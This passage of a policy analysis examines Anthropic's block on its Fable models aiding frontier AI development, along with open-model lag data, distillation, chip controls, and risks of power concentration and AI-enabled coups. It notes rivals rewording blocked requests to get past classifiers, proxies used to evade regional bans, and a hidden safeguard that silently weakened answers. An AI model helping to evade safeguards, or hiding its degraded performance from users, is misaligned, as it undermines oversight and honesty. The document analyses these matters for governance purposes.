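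The First Amendment doesn't stop a private company from refusing to help its customers. The main legal constraint on Anthropic's block is competition law, which usually lets a company choose whom it deals with but is stricter with monopolists and with rivals that agree to refuse the same customers. An industry-wide restriction would delay a careless developer more than Anthropic's restriction alone, but companies that agreed on one would take a greater legal risk. They could reduce that risk by adopting restrictions independently or by asking Congress to require them.

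### The Institute for Progress's alternative

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, examined their case. It found empirical support for the claim that AI research is moving rapidly towards full automation, but much less evidence on how much this would speed up progress or how dangerous it would be. IFP still thinks the possible harm is serious enough to justify preparing now.

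IFP uses "pacing" to mean a conditional policy. The government would first identify the kinds of automated research that could pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move staff and computing power away from that research. The company could use them to make AI safer, strengthen society's defences, or help more people use existing AI. AI could continue to improve much faster than it does today, as long as its abilities didn't make a dangerous jump every day or week.

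IFP makes 23 recommendations for the meantime. Companies would publish more about how far they have automated their research, and Congress would require them to be transparent about how they manage the risks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests AI models, would get at least $84 million a year and write guidelines for managing rapid improvement. Other recommendations cover technology for checking what data centres are used for, tighter controls on chips and chip-making equipment, protection of model weights, and talks with China. Several, including measures against distillation, would make it harder for foreign developers to catch up, but none of the 23 would have companies block their customers' AI research.

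IFP's criteria for choosing policies only partly support a block like Anthropic's. IFP wants measures that focus on serious and irreversible harm and slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. A block that affects very few requests slows that spread only slightly, but Anthropic applies it well before severe harm is likely. IFP is also concerned that a leading company could gain too much power if its internal models were far ahead of those available to the public. Withholding help from outsiders widens that gap, which a company could narrow by moving computing power from internal research to outside users.

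## What openness gives, and how long a restriction lasts

Outside researchers use frontier models as assistants to write code and run experiments, and they also study the models to find out what they can do and how they work. Anthropic's block on frontier development mainly affects the use of its model as an assistant. Outside researchers already couldn't examine the internal workings of Fable 5 because its weights were never public, but they may lose Claude's help with building tools to examine other models. Open weights allow both uses and limit how long a restriction on a closed model can matter.

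### What outsiders do with full access

Results are easiest to replicate when researchers have the model itself. Someone who has downloaded the weights can repeat an experiment on the same model years later, whereas Anthropic can change Fable 5's classifiers overnight or withdraw the model, as it did in June. Researchers also reuse one another's training data. Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* mentions Olmo 3, an open model trained partly on OpenThoughts, a public collection of worked reasoning examples.

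Independent testers benefit similarly. With the weights on their own computers, they can keep their questions secret, which the ARC Prize Foundation couldn't do with Fable 5. The US government's testing body, CAISI, examined GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and judged it significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. One of the October studies collected in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* used GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, to test whether AI could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into attacks before users received the update. The model produced working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. Trying this with Fable 5 would probably have triggered its cybersecurity classifiers.

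Some safety research involves building models. A group testing whether removing texts about weapons from the training data makes a model safer has to set up a pretraining pipeline, which Anthropic's June system card lists as an example of blocked work. A classifier given only the code may be unable to distinguish this group from a small frontier developer.

Outsiders also compete with new ideas. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, developers with little computing power can improve algorithms and data faster than richer rivals, copy those rivals' innovations, or train on their outputs. Only the first approach could let them overtake the leaders, and only if the improvements help small developers more than large ones, since a large company that adopts the same method can run it on ten times as many chips. The public may gain either way, because independent groups may find methods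 that a single company's agents would miss.

### Losses that researchers have described

Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, wrote in Interconnects on the day Fable 5 came out that he could not trust the best model in the world in his own professional field. Two days later, after Anthropic had agreed to make the hidden safeguard visible, Lambert praised the quick change but thought it didn't fully restore trust. One safety researcher asked many friends in the field whether their work would trigger the safeguard while it was hidden. Almost none could tell, so they were very hesitant to use Fable 5. The safeguard stayed hidden for only a few days.

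The visible block has also interrupted harmless work. One user asked Fable 5 to check possibly incorrect mathematics in a published machine learning paper and try to correct it, and the block switched the user to Opus 4.8. The user thought the answer was good and wouldn't have known about the switch without the notice. The flag looks like a mistake, but it did the user little harm.

Critics expect larger losses. They fear that safety research will slow down, that the block will gradually cover more kinds of work, and that academics and small developers will fall further behind, leaving more power with a few companies. Those harms are plausible, but the published complaints are about trust and individual requests, not projects delayed by months. The lack of such reports is only weak evidence that these delays are rare, because researchers who give up on an experiment seldom write about it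 and companies have reasons to keep delays private.

The restriction may also encourage people to build alternatives. A week after the chip company Nvidia released its open model Nemotron 3 Ultra, Lambert reported that the restriction had united and motivated other developers of open models. If more people now work on open models because they no longer trust Anthropic, alternatives will arrive sooner.

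### How soon a substitute arrives

A restriction stops delaying outsiders once a rival's public model, an unrestricted Claude model or an open one is equally good.

Rivals had models of similar general ability to Fable 5.1 almost immediately. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came out two days after it. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that in October the testing company Artificial Analysis gave 53 points on its general index to each of Fable 5.1, Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Anthropic's block on Fable 5.1 therefore delayed people with access to Astra very little, unless OpenAI blocks the same help or Fable 5.1 is much better at AI research than its general score suggests.

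Open models matter even if every closed developer introduces a block, because nobody can add one to weights that people have already downloaded. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far open models lag behind closed ones. For each open model, Raschka counted back from the day its weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high on another Artificial Analysis index, designed for comparisons over time.

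By this measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. It matched Fable 5.1, from the start of September. The strongest American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December and roughly matched the original Fable 5. Earlier leading open models were about two to six months behind at release.

An open model falls one day further behind every day until a better open model replaces it. By 3 December, Kimi was 93 days behind and Ergo was 177. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, five days after Kimi's weights were released, and Fable 5.2 scored 368 to Kimi's 337. So the restriction on any one model may lose most of its effect within months, but Anthropic can keep outsiders a few months behind as long as it continues to release better models.

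Epoch AI found that open models lagged behind closed ones by an average of four months from 1 January to 28 May 2026, up from three months in the period from January 2023 to October 2025. For each day, its researchers took the best open model available and looked for the latest date on which the best closed model had not been clearly better. To allow for errors in the scores, they resampled the benchmark results many times, recalculated their capabilities index each time, and counted the open model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of the recalculations. This threshold favours open models, and when the researchers instead required the open model's main score to be higher, the average lag for 2026 rose to six months.

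The best closed model led by an average of eight points over the same period. Cunningham and colleagues estimated very roughly that one point adds 9% to research productivity, so eight points would nearly double it. By Greenblatt's formula, a laboratory using the closed model would work about 1.46 times as fast as one using the open model, and six months of access would put it about 84 days ahead. This lead is probably too high, because the 9% comes from Anthropic employees' estimates of their own productivity. The estimate also applies only to a laboratory that can't use another company's closed model.

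### Why the lag in AI research may be different

General indexes provide little evidence of how well a model does AI research. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* lists the ten tests in the company's main index. They include command-line coding and scientific programming, but none is devoted to building AI models.

AI research involves long tasks, which is one reason to expect a longer lag. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, did about as well on short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it. On longer attacks against simulated networks, GLM-5.2 matched only Claude Opus 4.5, released seven months before it. If AI research follows the same pattern, open models will lag less at writing a piece of training code than at running a whole project.

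Open models also lag further behind closed ones on tests that their developers couldn't have seen. *How far behind are open models?* compares results from 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on the public ones and 8 to 10 months on the private ones. This may be because developers of open models tune them more heavily for public tests. A laboratory's own research problems are private too, so the longer figure may be a better guide to how far behind open models are on those problems.

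| Measure | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|
| General index, 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | 3 months |
| General index, January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | 4 months |
| Long hacking tasks (AISI) | 7 months |
| Public benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 4 to 6 months |
| Private benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8 to 10 months |

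Coding may be an exception. Lambert, again in Interconnects, expects open models to stay close behind in coding, because developers can train them on huge amounts of public code and check the results automatically. A kernel, for example, is easy to test for correctness and speed. The lag could therefore be shortest for the engineering tasks that Anthropic blocks, and engineering is the part of AI research in which current models help most.

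Testers could settle much of this by running Kimi K3.1 Pro and the unrestricted version of Fable 5.1 on the same research tasks, such as Anthropic's test of speeding up training code, to see how much longer a laboratory would need with the open model. They would need Anthropic's permission to turn off the classifiers.

### How distillation shortens the delay

In distillation, developers train a "student" model on the answers of a "teacher" model. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a small early example. In 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with another OpenAI model. They assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages and used these to train a model made by Alibaba, a Chinese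 technology company. They paid for each answer once and could reuse it as often as they liked.

Distillation can't reproduce everything the teacher can do, and the student still needs computing power. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, argues that distilled answers now serve mostly as a starting point, and that the big gains come from a later stage in which the model practises on problems whose solutions a computer can check. On this view, distillation saves time and money early on but doesn't replace the most important part of training.

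The US government considers distillation far more important. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued an advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development. They say the companies used a grey market of proxy services to get round regional bans, saved money by sharing premium subscriptions, and significantly shortened their development times. The agencies' summary gives no figure for the time saved.

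Two of the accusations are directly relevant to Fable 5's restriction. The agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, the predecessor of the current open-weight leader. If so, the separate classifier that Anthropic built to detect distillation didn't stop Moonshot from collecting the data. The agencies also say that MiniMax, besides using Claude as a source of training data, used Claude Code for its own software development in late 2025. That use is closer than distillation to what the block on frontier development is meant to prevent.

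The advisory's list of distilled models doesn't fit its dates. It includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have merged several campaigns into one list. The mistake doesn't show that the distillation never happened, but it is a reason not to rely on the advisory for exactly which American model contributed to which Chinese one.

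China rejected the accusations within two days. Its commerce ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique, said that American companies had distilled Chinese models too, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). The foreign ministry dismissed the advisory as smears (Stan, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, 2026). The commerce ministry is right that distillation is common, and the technique isn't illegal in itself. But Moonshot and others publish weights for anyone to use, so distilling those models is different from using proxies to evade a ban.

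People who know the industry disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers described it as one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* argues that Kimi K3 is so good that distillation can have contributed relatively little. But Kimi K3 ranked just below Claude Fable on the index the article cites, so its high score doesn't rule out substantial distillation from Fable.

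The number of exchanges doesn't show how much distillation helped either. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* gives figures of 3.4 million exchanges with Claude for Moonshot and 13 million for MiniMax, but a few thousand well-chosen answers might help more than millions of routine ones. To measure the effect, a developer would have to train the same model with and without the distilled answers and compare the two. Only the Chinese companies could do this for their own models, and they have little reason to publish the results.

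Blocking distillation from Claude may also matter less over time. Lambert points out that developers now use strong open models as teachers, so they don't need access to Claude or GPT. Once an open model is good enough, other developers can distil it and use it for engineering work, and its makers can't revoke their access.

Among other measures, the agencies advise American companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. Anthropic abandoned a similar approach to frontier development in June after researchers objected that they couldn't tell when it affected them. Customers wrongly suspected of distilling would have the same problem.

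### Restricting chips instead of answers

The US government also tries to slow Chinese developers by limiting their computing power. Chinese companies had been using advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them. A rule in force since 19 November requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026).

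Losing this access could delay a developer much more than losing Claude would. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all such access. That would add about six months to each release. In the earlier example with invented numbers, six months without the restricted Claude model delayed a rival by about 20 days.

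A delay of this size is plausible, although Moonshot's estimate is a forecast and the rule may not cut off all its access, since the US government can grant licences. By Greenblatt's formula, a laboratory would have to lose almost four-fifths of its computing power for its research to slow to half speed (0.21^0.45 ≈ 0.5). A smaller loss might double the time between releases, because the final training run also takes longer on fewer chips.

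Chip limits are harder to get around by rewording a request or switching to another company's model, and they affect experiments as well as coding. They are also much less targeted. A Chinese hospital project and a frontier training run may need the same chips, and the US rule singles out companies by country, regardless of how careful they are. Anthropic's block applies to everyone who uses the model but withholds only one kind of help.

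Distillation weakens chip controls by letting a developer with few chips get more out of them. Chip controls could make Anthropic's restriction last longer by delaying the open models that replace Claude. If Moonshot were the only source of leading open models and each were 64 days behind at release, the average lag would be about five months with a release every six months, and about eight months with one a year. But other developers would fill part of the gap, as Amazon has begun to do.

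### Publishing weights is permanent

The best argument for open weights is that people can examine and use the model without asking a company that may have reasons to refuse. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's model broke into its systems. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. The argument is even stronger for AI research, because most people who download a model lack the chips to train a frontier model with its help but can still use it to check published results, study its internal workings or look for safety problems.

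The best argument against releasing a model openly is that the developer can't correct a mistake afterward. If a tester discovers next year that Fable 5.2 can do something dangerous, Anthropic can block that use within days. Moonshot can't do the same for copies of Kimi that other people hold. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that users can also remove an open model's guardrails. Papadatos, a critic quoted by The Next Web, thinks Delangue overstates the benefit to defenders, because a criminal group can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. If a future open model could do AI research with little human help, anyone with enough chips could keep improving it unobserved.

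Whether to publish a model depends largely on how far it is ahead of what people already have. If several similar models are public, one more adds little danger and still gives outside researchers another system to study. If a model is the first to reach a new level of ability, publishing it can't be undone, and nobody will have had much time to look for problems. Open models used to be well behind the best closed ones, so their developers rarely had to decide whether to publish a model like that. But in October the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than every closed model except Claude Opus 5.5 on Artificial Analysis' main index.

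A developer can reduce the risk by offering a model as a service first and publishing the weights later, once outsiders have tested it. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, but waited only 12 days. OpenAI had taken nine months to publish all of GPT-2, a far weaker model.

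## Competitive advantage and concentration of power

A delay of a few months may do little for safety but still be worth a lot to a company that sells AI models. Anthropic's block on frontier development denies other developers the same help whether its purpose is to slow down careless ones or to protect Anthropic's business. In June the company gave reasons of both kinds and also cited national security. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reports that Anthropic justified the block partly by its contractual ban on building competing systems, which it called standard across the industry. A spokesperson also said that the United States and its allies have an advantage in chips and the software that runs them, and that Claude shouldn't help adversaries erode it, for example by optimising their chips.

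Commercial interest, national security and safety are all reasons to restrict access for a Chinese developer such as Moonshot, which competes with Anthropic, works in a rival state and publishes models whose safeguards anyone can remove. Slowing down an American laboratory with excellent safeguards would also help Anthropic commercially, but it would do nothing for national security and would improve safety only by lowering the overall pace of AI development.

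### What the contracts already forbid

Anthropic is right that such bans are standard. The table compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) with OpenAI's agreement for business customers (May 2025 version) and Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026).

| Terms | What customers may not do | Exceptions in the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, business customers | Use Claude to build a competing product or service, including by training competing models, or help anyone else to do so | Uses that Anthropic expressly approves |
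| Anthropic, consumers | Develop competing products or services, including by developing or training any AI or machine learning models | None |
| OpenAI, business customers | Use a model's output to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products | Models that sort or classify data, if the customer keeps them private, and models customised through OpenAI's own services |
| Google, Gemini API | Use the service to develop models that compete with it, or extract or replicate its models | None |

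These clauses apply regardless of how safe the competitor is, so even a developer with better safeguards than Anthropic's would break the contract. OpenAI's ban covers only output, but that includes code a model writes for a training system, so the ban is broader than it looks. Anthropic's consumer clause is vague enough to worry people who don't compete with the company. In *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, an online discussion of the first version of the block, one user asked others not to tell Anthropic that Claude Code was helping to fine-tune an open Llama model.

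Anthropic can ask business customers to verify their identity and what they are doing, and can suspend an account if it reasonably believes the customer is breaking the ban. This works against a company that has a reputation to protect and wants to remain a customer, but it does little against a developer who buys access through proxies and can replace a suspended account within minutes. Relying on a contract alone therefore gives rivals who break the ban an advantage over those who follow it.

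Anthropic offers this as a reason for enforcing the ban with classifiers, which check each request instead of relying on the customer's promises. But those rivals can keep rewording a blocked request, so the classifiers may stop them less often than they stop casual users. The argument also isn't specific to safety, because any company whose customers ignore its terms would like software that enforces them.

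### Monopoly, credibility and science

According to Goldman, Dean Ball wrote that the hidden version of the block gave far more credibility to people who dismiss AI safety as "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". His objection applies even if Anthropic was sincere. If a laboratory describes a measure that also hurts its competitors as a safety precaution, officials have a reason to ask whether its next warning is meant to protect its products. Laboratories and researchers with nothing to sell would lose credibility too.

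Ball objected mainly to the secrecy. According to Mowshowitz, Ball thought after the reversal that Anthropic should have known better but had corrected itself quickly, and that its other safeguards were crude but basically necessary. Making the block visible solves only part of the credibility problem, because Anthropic still decides what counts as dangerous and still benefits when it judges a rival's work to be dangerous.

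Behnam Neyshabur's objection also applies to the visible block. He argued that concentrating such capabilities "fundamentally slows scientific and technological progress" and harms humanity on balance. He imagined Claude refusing to help with AI for cancer, or becoming "a bit dumb" about AI for Alzheimer's disease. These examples are unlikely, since a group that trains a model on tumour scans rarely needs software for training across thousands of chips. Anthropic's separate biology block is more likely to hinder such a group.

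The general claim is stronger than the examples. In *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, Lambert describes science as a community in which many independent people evaluate one another's ideas. He thinks it is a mistake to expect a few laboratories with the best models to mediate all major discoveries. Such a laboratory might find good methods faster than anyone else, but outsiders couldn't test the methods it kept private, so its errors could last longer. How much this matters depends on how much research outsiders give up because of the block. Lambert found the visible version of it workable, though not ideal, because he could now test whether it affected him.

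*Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *The Batch*, accepts Anthropic's limits on hacking and biological weapons but objects to its limit on building competing models. It argues that this limit is unfair because Anthropic has benefited so much from open research, including work that Google Brain gave away. That is a good reason to think Anthropic owes something to the field, but a weaker reason to think sharing is still safe, since models could do very little when the early research came out.

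### The case for refusing to help rivals

Mowshowitz thinks it is reasonable, legally and otherwise, for a company like Anthropic to keep others from using its best product to build competing frontier models, even if its reasons are mostly commercial. He also thinks customers should compare the restricted Fable 5 with the older Opus model, which they would have had without it, because Anthropic was never going to give everyone Mythos 5. Blocked users also get the Opus model.

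Mowshowitz criticised Anthropic for insisting so strongly that the measure was only about safety. He also saw a tension in its position, since Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be well short of its threshold for automated research but still too helpful to rivals. Both judgements could be right, because a model can save a rival's engineers a lot of time long before it can replace them.

Anthropic may have another commercial reason, which it hasn't given. If the company trained Claude on internal documents, Claude's detailed answers about training systems could reveal methods that Anthropic used a lot of computing power to discover.

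Anthropic's right to refuse its rivals is not evidence that refusing them makes anyone safer, so the safety defence has to be argued separately. One participant in the discussion of the silent safeguards complained that too many organisations were starting projects on recursive self-improvement while disclosing little about safety, and that they relied heavily on existing models for research and coding. If that is accurate, a block would restrict some of the people it should, and Anthropic's commercial gain would be a side effect.

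### How a private lead could grow

A laboratory that keeps its best model to itself can use it to build a better one, which it can also withhold. This could turn a small lead into a large one. Suppose a rival's best model improves by 10 points a year on a capability index, and the leader starts 4 points ahead. Each point of the lead makes the leader's research 5% faster than the rival's. The 5% is roughly what Greenblatt's formula gives if one point adds 9% to research productivity, as Cunningham and colleagues estimated. The other numbers are invented.

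1. In the first year the leader works 20% faster, so it gains 12 points to the rival's 10. The lead grows to 6.
2. In the second year it works 30% faster and gains 13 points. The lead grows to 9.
3. In the third year it works 45% faster and gains 14.5 points. The lead grows to 13.5.

Rivals can also copy. They read papers, hire the leader's staff and train on its models' answers. If they close a fixed share of the lead at the end of each year, then:

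lead next year = lead now × (1 + rival's yearly gain × speed-up per point) × (1 − share copied)

| Share of the lead that rivals copy each year | Change in the lead each year | Lead after three years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% larger | 13.5 points |
| 20% | 20% larger | 6.9 points |
| One third | No change | 4 points |
| Half | 25% smaller | 1.7 points |

In this example, the lead grows if rivals copy less than a third of it each year. If the rival gained 20 points a year instead of 10, rivals would have to copy half of the lead each year to stop it from growing. Faster AI progress therefore makes a lead harder to close, other things being equal.

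The leader also has to find improvements that nobody else has found. If each point of the lead makes the next improvement 3% harder to find, the net advantage per point falls from 5% to 2%, and the lead grows by only 20% a year even if nobody copies the leader. If each point makes the next improvement 7% harder to find, the lead shrinks even without copying.

So a lead is most likely to grow when the private model is much better than anything rivals can use, the leader has enough chips to test its extra ideas, and its methods stay secret. Whatever their purpose, Anthropic's redactions from METR's report help keep the company's methods secret. Rivals are more likely to catch up if they have more chips, if researchers change jobs or publish, or if another company sells them an equally good model.

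The block on Fable models adds less to this process than Anthropic's unreleased models do. Removing the block would let rivals use Fable 5.2 for frontier development, but it wouldn't give them a stronger internal model. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export*, an essay on the government's June order, suggests that the gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 may have been modest even for Anthropic's own research, but was large enough that Anthropic weakened Fable 5's machine learning abilities. That decision is only weak evidence about the size of the gap, since a company might protect a small advantage if doing so took little effort.

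So far, public results don't show one company pulling away. In October the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had the same score on Artificial Analysis' main index. But a private lead would not appear in the index until the leader released its model. METR found that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace, while Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up. If both are right and the difference lasts, Anthropic should begin to draw ahead of Google.

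### One company far ahead, or many close together

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report by the safety organisation Apollo Research, predicts that companies will use their most advanced systems internally first, and warns that power could then concentrate inside a company without outsiders noticing or being able to restrain it. A company that automates its research could improve its models for months while the public, its customers and the government see only older ones.

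In *AI-Enabled Coups*, written for Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider an extreme case, in which a small group uses AI to seize power. People who want to seize power have always needed the cooperation of many others, who can refuse. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, a small group with exclusive access to the best systems would no longer need that cooperation. Among other measures, the paper recommends giving several independent groups access to powerful capabilities, so that no one group has them alone.

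This danger is still some way off. In August Claude did none of Anthropic's research fully autonomously, so the company depended on staff who could object, resign or talk to reporters. That protection weakens as AI takes over more of the work. Restricting access removes one way for outsiders to stay close behind, though it doesn't create the danger.

Having many developers close behind is also dangerous, because it gives the leader a reason to shorten its tests or to decide that a worrying result is probably nothing. In August, OpenAI paused one stage of training for two weeks after a warning about its Astra model. A company with a six-month lead could pause for that long several times and stay ahead, but a company with a ten-day lead would lose it after a single pause.

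A lead gives a company time for safety work but doesn't ensure that the company uses it that way. Anthropic's scaling policy does commit it to delay if it is clearly far ahead and can't yet show that the risk is contained. This commitment could take effect if the block ever gave Anthropic a lead that large, but Anthropic itself would judge the evidence.

Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* reports that Anthropic wants the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but only through worldwide coordination, because otherwise the "least cautious" could catch up. Signers of the July statement on pacing automated AI research included chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. A coordinated slowdown would address racing without making one company dominant,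 though it would tend to preserve whatever lead existed when it began.

In *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier argues that companies racing each other keep their safety trade-offs secret and ask the public to trust them. He would prefer publicly funded open-source models whose origins and biases people can examine. These would reduce dependence on a few companies, but building one at the frontier would add another developer to the race, and its weights could help all the others.

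### Tests that could separate the motives

An observation helps to distinguish two motives only if it is more likely under one than the other. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company mainly concerned with safety would offer university researchers vetted access 60% of the time, and one mainly concerned with profit 30% of the time. If no offer comes, the odds in favour of safety fall by a factor of 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. Someone who began 50% confident that safety was the main concern should move to about 36%, which is still far from certainty. A company can also have both motives, so the tests are better evidence of what a restriction is designed to do than of what anyone privately intended.

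| Question | Answer that would favour the safety explanation | Anthropic's record |
|---|---|---|
| Can vetted researchers who don't compete with Anthropic use the full model to study AI? | Yes | It has programmes for cybersecurity and biology, but its June announcement offered none for AI research |
| Can competitors with good safeguards get an exemption? | Yes | The business terms allow approved exceptions but list no safety criteria |
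| Is the block narrower than the contract? | Yes | It covers frontier development, not every competing product |
| Does the block cost Anthropic much? | Yes, with reservations | It costs little revenue and some goodwill |
| Does Anthropic support limits that would bind it too? | Yes | Its chief executive signed the July statement, but the company won't pause alone |

Anthropic offers no vetted access for AI researchers, which counts somewhat against the explanation that it restricts access for safety. It could give access to university groups that have too few chips to train a frontier model, still exclude well-funded careless developers, and lose almost none of the protection that the restriction provides.

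The narrowness of the block is evidence that Anthropic is not only protecting its sales. A company with only that aim would have good reason to stop customers from building small, cheap models to replace Claude in their own products, since far more customers could do that than could train a frontier model. Anthropic's contract forbids building competing products of any size, but the company says its classifiers do not affect the vast majority of machine learning work. Its recent examples of blocked work also include kernels for certain non-standard chips, which fits the national security explanation better than a wish to hold back American rivals that use Nvidia chips.

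The cost of the block is harder to interpret. Anthropic estimated that the first version would affect 0.03% of traffic. Losing that share of its preliminary second-quarter revenue of $11.5 billion would have cost about $3.5 million. The real loss is probably smaller, because many blocked users still pay for an answer from the weaker model. The public backlash, which came just over a week after Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public, may have cost more. But Anthropic didn't choose that cost in advance, so it is weak evidence of the company's priorities.

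Even a large, deliberate sacrifice wouldn't settle the matter, because a company may give up sales to keep a rival weak. Competition law treats such a sacrifice as a warning sign. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), the US Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a company that owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen. The company had stopped offering a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth, and refused to sell its own tickets to that rival even at full price. The court took the company's willingness to give up those sales as evidence that it wanted to harm the rival.

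The case is an exception to the general rule that a company may choose its customers. In *Trinko* (2004), the same court placed it at or near the outer limit of liability. A plaintiff bringing a similar claim against Anthropic would also have to prove monopoly power, which would be difficult while OpenAI and Google sell models of about the same ability. Proving it would become easier if Anthropic's private lead kept growing, because rivals would then have no comparable alternative.

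## Limits that would reach the developer's own use

Anthropic's block applies only to its customers. Its own researchers can still use its best models, including unreleased ones, to build new models, and the doubling in pace that METR found was inside Anthropic. Someone who worries mainly about careless developers may accept this difference. But Anthropic says it also worries about the overall pace of AI development, which a leading company's use of its own models probably affects more than anything its customers do.

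### Howard's proposal

Just after Fable 5 came out, Jeremy Howard, a researcher and co-founder of the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, proposed the opposite arrangement, in which the laboratory with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for work on frontier AI but would let all other developers do so (thread quoted in Willison, 2026). He argues that the frontier would then stay where it is "by definition", and that the rule would avoid a dangerous imbalance of power.

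Howard doesn't want to slow down AI self-improvement, and would prefer to open it to as many people as possible. But Howard argues that if a company does want to slow it down and has the best model, it should prevent its own staff from using that model for this work. This is a fair test of whether a company means what it says, but frontier AI would still keep advancing.

The rule takes one tool away from the leader, which keeps its engineers, chips and older models. METR attributes about 80% of Anthropic's recent increase in pace to AI. If that is right, Anthropic without any AI assistance would still improve its models about as fast as it did before the increase.

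Rivals would also catch up. Suppose a laboratory improves its models by 12 points a year if it can use the best model and by 10 if it has to use the next best, and the leader starts 4 points ahead of its only rival.

1. Under Howard's rule the leader gains 10 points a year and the rival 12, so the rival draws level after two years. The frontier has moved 20 points in that time, instead of 24.
2. Once the rival is ahead, it has the top-ranked model and must stop using it for frontier work. The former leader may now use that model.
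3. The two keep changing places. Each is under the ban about half the time, so the frontier moves by about 11 points a year.

In this invented example, the rule slows progress by a sixth at first and by a twelfth later. It would slow progress more if the best model were far better than the next best. It keeps the two laboratories close together, but it helps a careless rival as much as a careful one.

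The leader may also be unclear, as when Anthropic, OpenAI and Google tied on a general index in October. Public rankings cover only models that outsiders can test, so a company could escape the ban by keeping its best model private. The rule would then give companies a reason to release less.

Outsiders also can't see what a company's staff ask its models to do. An engineer might use the banned model to speed up the software that serves customers, then reuse the same code for training. If nobody can check compliance, a leading company that obeys the rule may lose its lead to a competitor that breaks it.

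### Slowing down if others do

In *When AI builds itself*, published in June, Anthropic says it expects that it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. A pause would require several well-funded laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and to agree on what starts it, what ends it and who decides.

A laboratory could pause alone immediately, but Anthropic thinks this would mostly change which company was in front. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses game theory to describe the companies' problem. All of them might prefer a general slowdown to a race, but each does better by going faster, whatever the others do. A promise to slow down if the others do can solve this problem once each company can see what the others are doing. Until then, the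 promise requires nothing of Anthropic, because its condition is never met.

Anthropic thinks limits on AI would be harder to verify than limits on many weapons, because a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo and the chips used for training have many ordinary uses. It has promised to help build verification systems.

In late July, employees of the leading companies asked the US government to help with the same problem by supporting international work on "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). An early version of their statement listed 1,171 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan; the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines; and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier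 Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies.

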